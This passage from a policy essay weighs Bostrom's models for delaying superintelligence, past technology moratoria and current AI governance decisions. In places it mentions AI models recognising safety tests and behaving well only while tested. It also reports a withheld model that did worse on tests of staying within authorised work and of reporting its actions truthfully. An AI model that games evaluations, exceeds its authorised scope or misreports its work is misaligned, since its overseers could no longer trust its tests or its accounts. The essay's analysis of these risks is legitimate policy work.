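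He limits the analysis to the interests of people who are alive now. On this view, which philosophers call person-affecting, human extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the people who would otherwise have been born do not count. He leaves an analysis that includes them for future work, and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

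Bostrom's first model is a single choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone could have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

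The highest acceptable risk is much lower if superintelligence would bring smaller benefits. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. Even these are very large risks to take with everyone's life. Bostrom's method allows them because a person who is certain to die in 40 years and cares only about expected years of life should accept almost any gamble with a large enough prize.

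### How long to wait for safety

A real decision is not between now and never, because researchers may be able to make the system safer first. In Bostrom's second model, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p₀* and falls by the same percentage each year. Meanwhile, 2.5 per cent of people die each year from ordinary causes. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)],

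where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (0.025), *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007), and *r* is the rate of safety progress, equal to −ln(1 − *g*) if the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these results:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
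| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Launch once the risk is below | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away. When safety work is very fast, researchers finish most of it soon, so the wait is short. When it is very slow, waiting achieves little, and launching is the better choice even at a risk of 50 per cent. The longest delays therefore come from a high initial risk combined with progress that is slow but still useful. If safety research is getting nowhere, that is usually an argument against a long halt on Bostrom's assumptions, unless the danger is extreme.

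In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, because distant centuries of life then matter less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. People who dislike gambling with the years they already expect should wait longer, and a medical breakthrough that cut ordinary death rates would also justify more delay.

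The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is old, ill or miserable has less to lose and less time to wait than a healthy young person. Bostrom thinks society should generally launch sooner if it gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers recommend. Delay is easiest for people whose lives are already long and pleasant, so caution doesn't necessarily protect the vulnerable.

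### Fast, then slow

The practical advice comes from a third model, in which the rate of safety progress changes over time. Before anyone has built a system capable of superintelligence, researchers can work only on weaker models and theory. Once it exists, they can examine the system itself and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. A month's pause once the system exists would therefore improve safety much more than a month's pause today.

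He therefore suggests that developers go "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before they deploy it fully. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, developers should speed up the earlier stage to begin the productive pause sooner.

Bostrom would have test results determine the length of the pause. In one version of the model, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass lowers that average to about 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. One pass is far from proof of safety, but a policy that responds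 to a series of results is better than an end date fixed in advance.

Bostrom's argument for a pause also relies on option value, but with most of the learning at the end of development. It depends on developers being able to study a very powerful system before it can do serious harm, which MIRI's researchers doubt. Bostrom also assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. If the system could recognise the test and behave well, the results would be much less informative, and the pause might make developers more confident without making anyone safer.

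The advice also assumes that a developer who has hurried to reach the capability will then stop. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leaders are currently only a few months apart. Whether governments could enforce a longer pause is a separate problem. Bostrom lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, for instance by coming too early and making people unwilling to pause again. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

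### Whose interests, and whose consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds that disclaimer inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", which lets Bostrom argue for haste and then disown the conclusion. He thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if policymakers might take it literally. Readers who discussed Bostrom's paper online made a similar complaint, that the surgery analogy would spread much more widely than the assumptions behind it.

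Bostrom has replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also notes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. His critics answer that caring less about future people is very different from giving them no weight at all. They seem right, and even a small weight makes a large difference. One reader suggested a case in which people would give up a tenth of their own expected lifespan for later generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if future generations count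 fully and waiting makes extinction less likely.

Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Many people would turn down a thousand years of life if it came with a large risk of everyone dying, and they may care about their descendants or the survival of humanity for its own sake. Bostrom discusses concern for other people alive today, but not for people not yet born. He argues that this concern roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren while the young may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents.

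The analogy also fails on consent. A surgeon asks the patient, who can refuse, but a company that launched superintelligence would expose everybody to the risk. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Its claims about life expectancy could all be correct without giving anyone the right to take the risk on other people's behalf.

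Average life expectancy also hides who gains. Suppose only one person in twenty received the 1,400-year life and everyone else still had 40 years. The average after a successful launch would be 108 years, and a 63 per cent risk of killing everyone would be acceptable under the simple model, even though nineteen people in twenty would have nothing to gain. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, which several readers feared, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the system.

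Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. Research on ageing might extend lives considerably without it, perhaps with help from more limited AI. Bostrom agrees that progress in this research would justify launching superintelligence later, and he models a sharp fall in death rates, but he does not estimate how likely such a fall is. His argument depends heavily on that likelihood, because the surgery analogy assumes that the patient has no other treatment. If specialised medical AI could extend most people's lives by a few decades, fewer people would die during the delay, and researchers would have longer to make superintelligence safe.

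## Whether a closed path stays closed

MIRI's researchers think a halt to superintelligence might have to last for decades. Scientists and governments have closed other technological paths for periods ranging from a few months to more than fifty years. A closure can end because the people who imposed it lift it, or fail while still in force because somebody secretly breaks it.

### Recombinant DNA

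In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and multiply it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg dropped the plan. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and adding DNA from animal viruses to them. They acknowledged that the danger was only a possibility.

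Nobody inspected laboratories, but few groups had mastered the technique, their leaders mostly knew one another, and no serious breach came to light. The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, including weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, their guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research in America, and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide.

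The delay did little harm. By 1982 the drug company Eli Lilly was selling insulin made by engineered bacteria. Commercial and scientific demand can also strain a rule. In 1977, during the race to make insulin, a team in San Francisco used a DNA carrier before NIH had certified it. NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as experience revealed no special danger, and in *Request for Comment* (2026) it proposed to replace them. The new policy would cover all biohazards but remove "red tape" for low-risk research.

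Asilomar's organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier. This is a good example of framing, because the scientists settled how to do the work safely without asking outsiders what the work was for.

### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s many governments had lost interest in biological weapons. Weather makes them unreliable, they can infect the attacker's own troops, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson also warned American officials that if they perfected a cheap weapon of mass destruction, poorer countries could copy it. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they may work with dangerous germs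 for peaceful or protective purposes.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian drug research centres. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

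In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, an explanation that some Western scientists, including Meselson, found plausible for years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. So even after a fatal accident in a large city, the cause stayed in dispute for over a decade. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States, said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, nobody could have proved to him that they weren't.

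Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose legitimate secrets. Nearly every country now belongs to the convention, and most have never had a serious biological weapons programme. The convention is probably part of the reason, but many of these countries would not have wanted the weapons anyway. They gave up little by accepting the ban because vaccine research stayed legal, although the Soviet Union used the same exception to hide its weapons programme.

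### Supersonic flight over land

Aircraft flying faster than sound create shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets make more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. The agency explains in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that officials prohibited the speed itself, rather than setting a noise limit, because researchers could not then identify an acceptable level of boom. Violations were easy to detect because everyone under the flight path could hear them.

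The ban has lasted 53 years, partly because demand was weak. Congress had already stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971. The Anglo-French Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed, but it used so much fuel that only fourteen went into airline service.

A new flying technique and a sympathetic president reopened the path. At the right speed and altitude, the atmosphere bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. The startup Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025, and in June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, the order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, but the FAA published its proposal only in July 2026. The proposal would let airlines fly at any speed if the pressure from the boom stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot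 at the ground, roughly a twentieth of what Concorde produced. The FAA aims to finish this rule, and another on takeoff and landing noise, by mid-2027, as AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* reports.

The cost of the ban is hard to estimate. The FAA expects the change to save the industry about $1.6 million in applications for special permission, but that figure leaves out the aircraft that nobody designed. The ban applied to speed rather than noise, so even a quiet supersonic airliner would have been illegal, and companies had little reason to develop one. An exception for special test flights limited the damage. The FAA had allowed these flights from the start, partly so that future aircraft could show that they made no boom on the ground, and Boom Supersonic used the exception half a century later.

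### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe a new ability, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it. Supporters think such experiments show which mutations to watch for and help scientists prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic, and think safer methods could provide much of the same knowledge.

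After several accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding in October 2014 for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Officials had little data on how likely a pathogen was to escape, because no single body collects reports of laboratory accidents. In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

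People still argue about whether the pause should have stopped one project. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology used NIH money to put spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host, from eight coronaviruses into another bat coronavirus. The altered virus could infect human cells, but so could the original, so the project's defenders say the researchers had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly agreed that the pause did not apply. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* accuses the agency's reviewers of relying on assumptions instead of checking. The article comes from a campaign group and is not neutral, but the dispute reveals a weakness in the pause, which depended on a funder applying a contested definition to its own grants.

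The rules then changed with the administration. President Biden's officials wrote a stricter policy that was due to start on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months after the deadline. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that could have serious consequences for society and that have any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one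 depends on the possible consequences of the work.

Enforcement is much stronger than in 2014. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the policy, a new review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that it does not each year, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy works through federal funding, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens is in the private sector. Officials acknowledge that stopping all such work would require a new law. Congress would also have to act to create public oversight fully independent of the departments that fund the research (Reason, 2025).

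The broad definition has drawbacks. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that forty projects have been on hold since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency has issued detailed guidance and the review body exists.

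### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

Two cancelled experiments have shaped the field. In Britain, the SPICE project planned to spray a small amount of water from a balloon one kilometre up, to test the equipment. Campaigners objected, and in 2012 the project's leader cancelled the test, citing the lack of rules for such work and a patent application by people connected with the project. At Harvard, the SCoPEx team planned to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. The first flight, planned for Sweden, would have released nothing. After protests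 from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, the project's advisory committee recommended in 2021 that the flight be postponed. Harvard ended the project in 2024. No law prohibited either experiment, and neither could have affected the climate.

In 2022 scholars led by Frank Biermann of Utrecht University proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would refuse to fund the technology's development, grant patents on it, allow outdoor experiments or deploy it. Biermann and his allies argue that no existing institution could fairly set the world's temperature, and that the hope of a technical remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They also worry that if the world came to depend on sunlight-reflecting particles and then stopped releasing them, it would warm very quickly.

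Supporters of research reply that a government facing a terrible heatwave might use the technology anyway, knowing very little about its effects. Experiments could also reveal that it does not work or that it damages the ozone layer, either of which would be a good reason to abandon it. By the same reasoning, economists value a pause only if somebody learns something during it. Researchers can answer some of these questions with computer models, but the models' predictions depend on how the particles grow and clump together, which researchers need to measure.

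The case for small solar geoengineering experiments is stronger than the case for deployment, yet opponents have so far mainly stopped experiments. The university researchers they stopped were the easiest to stop, because they had announced their plans and set up advisory committees. Make Sunsets, an American startup, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 without asking anyone. The Mexican government learned of it afterwards and said it would ban the practice. In 2024 governments at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree even to set up an expert group on solar geoengineering.

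In May 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research that includes small outdoor tests, and later that year the company Stardust raised $60 million to develop its own particles. Florida also outlawed geoengineering in 2025, as Tennessee had done earlier. The field entered 2026 with more money than when SPICE began, but without any international rule. A non-use agreement would at least apply to companies as well as universities. Other countries would notice the fleet of aircraft needed to cool the planet, but they could easily miss a small balloon.

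### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms use right-handed DNA and mostly left-handed building blocks for proteins. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, viruses and predators that depend on the shape of molecules might fail to recognise or digest it, so it could spread almost unchecked through people, animals and plants.

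Nobody has made a mirror cell. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had worked towards making mirror cells, published a warning and asked others not to create them. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published at the same time, describes the work as a small subfield with little funding, whose researchers had expected mirror life to be harmless because it would interact so little with ordinary life. According to BBC Science Focus, the European Union, the United States and China all funded related projects in the past, but no group is known to be trying to build mirror organisms, and experts think it would take 10 to 30 years.

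Scientists at a 2025 conference held in the spirit of Asilomar declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on potential misuse. The American policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But no government had passed a law against creating them by September, according to Huxiu, and scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found that scientists increasingly agree, but that firmer policy commitments are needed.

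People have lost little from the closure so far because they can get most of the likely benefits another way. Mirror molecules could serve as long-lasting drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell. The United Nations University (UNU) describes the risks of the molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

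Deciding where to stop on the route to a mirror cell is harder. A mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that builds proteins, would make large mirror proteins much easier to produce, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. The World Health Organization reports in *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line. Researchers who stop before the ribosome give up some useful chemistry, while stopping only before the whole cell may leave a last step that a reckless group could take alone. Some of the scientists behind the original warning argue in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough, because it would be very hard to stop a determined person once the technology existed.

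### What made closures last

Five conditions seem to help a closed path stay closed: few people can do the work, others can see them doing it, demand is weak, substitutes exist, and practitioners agree that they should stop.

| Closure | Few capable actors | Visible activity | Weak demand | Good substitutes | Practitioners agree | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, safer bacteria | Mostly | Held for months, until scientists lifted it |
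| Biological weapons | No | No | In most countries | Yes, other weapons | Not in the Soviet Union | Treaty survives, but the Soviet Union broke it |
| Supersonic flight over land | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, slower aircraft | No | In force for 53 years |
| Gain-of-function research | No | No | No | Disputed | No | Three-year pause, then repeated changes |
| Outdoor geoengineering tests | No | Only if large | No longer | Partly, computer models | No | Two tests stopped, others went ahead |
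| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Partly | Yes | For most uses | Mostly | Has held so far |

Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and some of these entries are judgements. But one condition can partly make up for the lack of another. Aircraft manufacturers never agreed to the supersonic ban, but the ban lasted because they could not break it unnoticed and had few customers for a faster aircraft. The biologists of 1974 badly wanted to continue, but they could keep to a pause that they expected to be short. The Biological Weapons Convention worked tolerably well in countries that did not want the weapons, but failed where a government wanted them, because nobody could see inside the laboratories.

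It also matters whether people know what would justify lifting the closure. Scientists resumed recombinant DNA work after they agreed on precautions, and the ban on supersonic flight began to ease when a company showed it could avoid the sonic boom. Both closures had a stated reason that someone could test. American rules on gain-of-function research have instead changed mainly when a new president took office, which makes it hard for a laboratory to plan five years of work.

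### Technologies that nobody remembers

Well-known cases like these six may give a misleading picture. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back from a technology, because histories give much more space to weapons that armies built than to plans that were abandoned. He points out that states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the planning stage. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more investigation.

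Other biases make restraint look more common than it is. Engineers abandon many ideas because the ideas are expensive or don't work, and a historian may mistake that for caution. One of Maas's examples is the early electric car, which he says lost ground partly because drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. The limits of early batteries explain this at least as well. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate, but thinks treaty commitments, public pressure or fear of the risks did play a part in a few cases.

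Violations can also be secret, so a historian writing in 1985 might have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a clear success. The restraint on mirror bacteria is too recent to count for much, since nobody has yet been able to break it. The record is good evidence that a government can sometimes keep a technology closed, but a poor basis for estimating how often it will succeed.

### How frontier AI compares

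Frontier AI meets the first condition only for a short time. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest publicly available models. The best open-weight models, which come mostly from China, are some months behind. If only the three leaders paused, others would soon catch up, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A closure also has to come before a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

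Training a frontier model is fairly visible because it takes large data centres, specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It is closer in this respect to supersonic flight than to germ warfare. But an inspector outside a data centre cannot tell whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. A fermentation plant poses a similar problem, since it can make vaccines or weapons. Better training methods are even harder to detect, because a few researchers can develop them on much smaller machines.

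The biggest difference between advanced AI and the technological paths that stayed closed is demand. Maas suggests that restraint is easier when a technology takes many steps to build, the reward is uncertain and none of the intermediate steps is profitable. Mirror bacteria nearly fit this description. By contrast, companies can sell almost every improvement on the way to superintelligence, so customers who already use AI and investors who have paid for the next model would lose something if development halted. Specialised systems could replace some of what general-purpose models do, such as medical research, but they are a poor substitute for a single system that can write software, translate a contract and tutor a child.

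Practitioners are also divided. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but all three companies kept building more capable models. Several of the biologists who warned about mirror life gave up work of their own, though they had much less to lose than the AI companies and no rival a few months behind them.

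A general halt to frontier AI would therefore need far better inspection than the Biological Weapons Convention has, and governments would have to impose it despite strong demand for the technology. Narrower closures are more likely to last where few people want what they prohibit. A ban on models that help design dangerous viruses, for instance, would affect almost no commercial uses. The American policy of July 2026 does not yet go that far. It leaves purely computational design legal in most cases, but sets up a group of officials to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. Even a narrow closure can be hard to check if the work needs only a computer, as with the pause in AI cryptography research that American officials reportedly requested in December 2026.

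## What the dispute implies for five decisions about AI

Governments and companies decide whether to publish a model, cancel a launch, pause one kind of research, pass a law or fund a grant programme, but they rarely decide whether AI as a whole should go ahead. Each decision gives some people more options and others fewer, and some decisions are much easier to undo than others.

| Decision | Who gains options | Who loses them | How hard it is to reverse |
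| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a model's weights | Anyone with the hardware to run it | The developer, and governments that might want it withdrawn | Impossible once people have copies |
| Holding back a finished model | The developer, which can study it for longer | Customers | Easy, though rivals may get ahead |
| Pausing AI research on code-breaking | Intelligence agencies, and perhaps defenders | Cryptographers outside government | Easy to lift, but nobody gets the lost months back |
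| Replacing state AI laws with one federal rule | Developers and Congress | State legislatures | Takes another act of Congress |
| Funding alternatives to the dominant kind of AI | Researchers outside the leading companies | Other claimants on the same money | Easy to stop, slow to restart |

### Publishing a model's weights

In late October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, The Next Web reported. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models.

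People who download a model can run it without the developer's permission, examine how it works and train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, and a small company can build a product without worrying that its supplier will cut it off. In practice, however, hardware limits this freedom. If each parameter takes up one byte, Large 4 needs about a terabyte of memory, or thirteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, so most people who want to use it will have to rent the chips.

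Once a model's weights are released, neither the developer nor the government can reverse the decision. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a Centre for Future Generations report, that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Anyone can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

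Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe. Government AI safety institutes would set danger thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Developers could publish most models as they do now. If a model was above the threshold but valuable to science, they would let only vetted researchers download it, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with health data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could experiment without holding the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

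Vetted downloads are the weakest part of this scheme, because a single leak can make the weights public. If 200 institutions held the weights and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With 20 institutions it would be 18 per cent. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. Sandboxes are much safer, though they rule out some research that needs direct access to the weights.

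Thierer would probably let Mistral and Amazon publish their models. Winter and Bullock would want government testers to examine such models first, so that officials at least understood them before they became impossible to recall. MIRI's draft treaty would probably have prevented Mistral from training Large 4, because a model of that size likely exceeds the treaty's limit on computation. Advocates of plural paths have some reason to welcome the release, but it spreads one trajectory widely without adding another, since the thousands of people who fine-tune Large 4 are all working with the same kind of AI.

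The main factual dispute is about how much a new release adds to what a malicious person can already do. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 model might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues point out that these benchmarks and Anthropic's risk tests measure different things, but if R1 was as useful to a weapon-maker as Opus 4, Anthropic's caution achieved little. Ergo seems to add little, at least in coding. According to The Rundown AI, it passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own test, against 85 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other tests.

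Comparing a new release only with what is already available can mislead if every developer does it in turn. Each release may look harmless because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, but after ten such releases the public may have a model that no government would have allowed in one step. Regulators therefore need a fixed threshold as well as this comparison.

Keeping weights private also only delays others from getting the same capability. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 by the end of 2031, and many more people could build one without being noticed. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. If they repair vulnerable software, and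 if companies that make DNA to order learn to screen their customers, a two-year delay could prevent a great deal of harm. If nobody does anything, the same harm happens two years later, and honest users go without the model in the meantime.

### Holding back a finished model

A developer that keeps its weights private can still decide not to launch a model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October and to carry out more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than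 Predecessor'*, 2026). One tested whether the model kept to the work that people had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. Poor results on these tests are a particular concern for a model that is supposed to need less supervision.

In mid-November OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers therefore waited perhaps six weeks longer than planned for an improvement, and could use older models in the meantime. Companies now replace their models every few months, so six weeks is a noticeable share of a model's commercial life. But if the model really was deceiving its users, the delay was a small harm compared with thousands of businesses using it.

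Outsiders can learn something from OpenAI's voluntary decision to give up a launch. If Koh and Sanguanmoo are right about companies that are eager to expand, the test results were probably alarming. But GPT-6.2 may also have been nearly ready, in which case OpenAI gave up very little. Which explanation is right affects how much people can rely on companies to hold back models when they would lose a lot by doing so.

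GPT-6.2 may well be a real improvement, but its later release alone doesn't show this, because an unsafe model can pass a safety test by luck. If the chance of that were 20 per cent, a developer that tested five versions without fixing anything would have a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one pass. A pass after a failure is therefore much more convincing if the developer can say what caused the failure and what it changed.

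Thierer could cite the episode as a success, because a company found and dealt with a fault without a regulator. Winter and Bullock would also want the government to receive the results, so that it could compare them with those of other developers. Their proposed protection for whistleblowers would matter if managers had overruled the safety team. Someone who favours open appraisal would ask why one company, using its own tests and standards, should decide alone what counts as acceptable deception in a product that so many people use.

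MIRI's researchers thought the decision came too late in the process. A developer that cancels a launch can still use the model to write code or help build the next one. If the danger is a system that acts against the people who run it, the risk begins during training, before a rule that covers only public release would apply.

The American government also seems to hold models back. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release. He likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it as "smart, proactive thinking". It gives officials an early look at powerful systems, which is much of what Winter and Bullock want. But if nobody publishes the reasons for the decisions, other developers cannot learn from them and voters cannot object to them. A government could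 also use such a power to favour one company, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

All four positions depend on how well tests detect dangerous behaviour. If tests detect it reliably, developers can guard against most harms with little sacrifice by holding back the occasional bad model. If a capable model can recognise a test and behave well during it, developers will mostly hold back the models that are bad at hiding their faults.

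### Pausing AI research on code-breaking

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a secret key. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also did not affect the official American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are newer methods that rely on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers.

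The dispute with cryptographers is about what happened next. VandeHei reports that the companies had been talking to the government since the summer, and had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, that they were progressing much faster than expected. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. In a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Anthropic had reportedly stopped in October and Google in November. The agency was also considering security clearances for people who do such work, limits on what customers could do with commercial models, and a right to see significant findings first.

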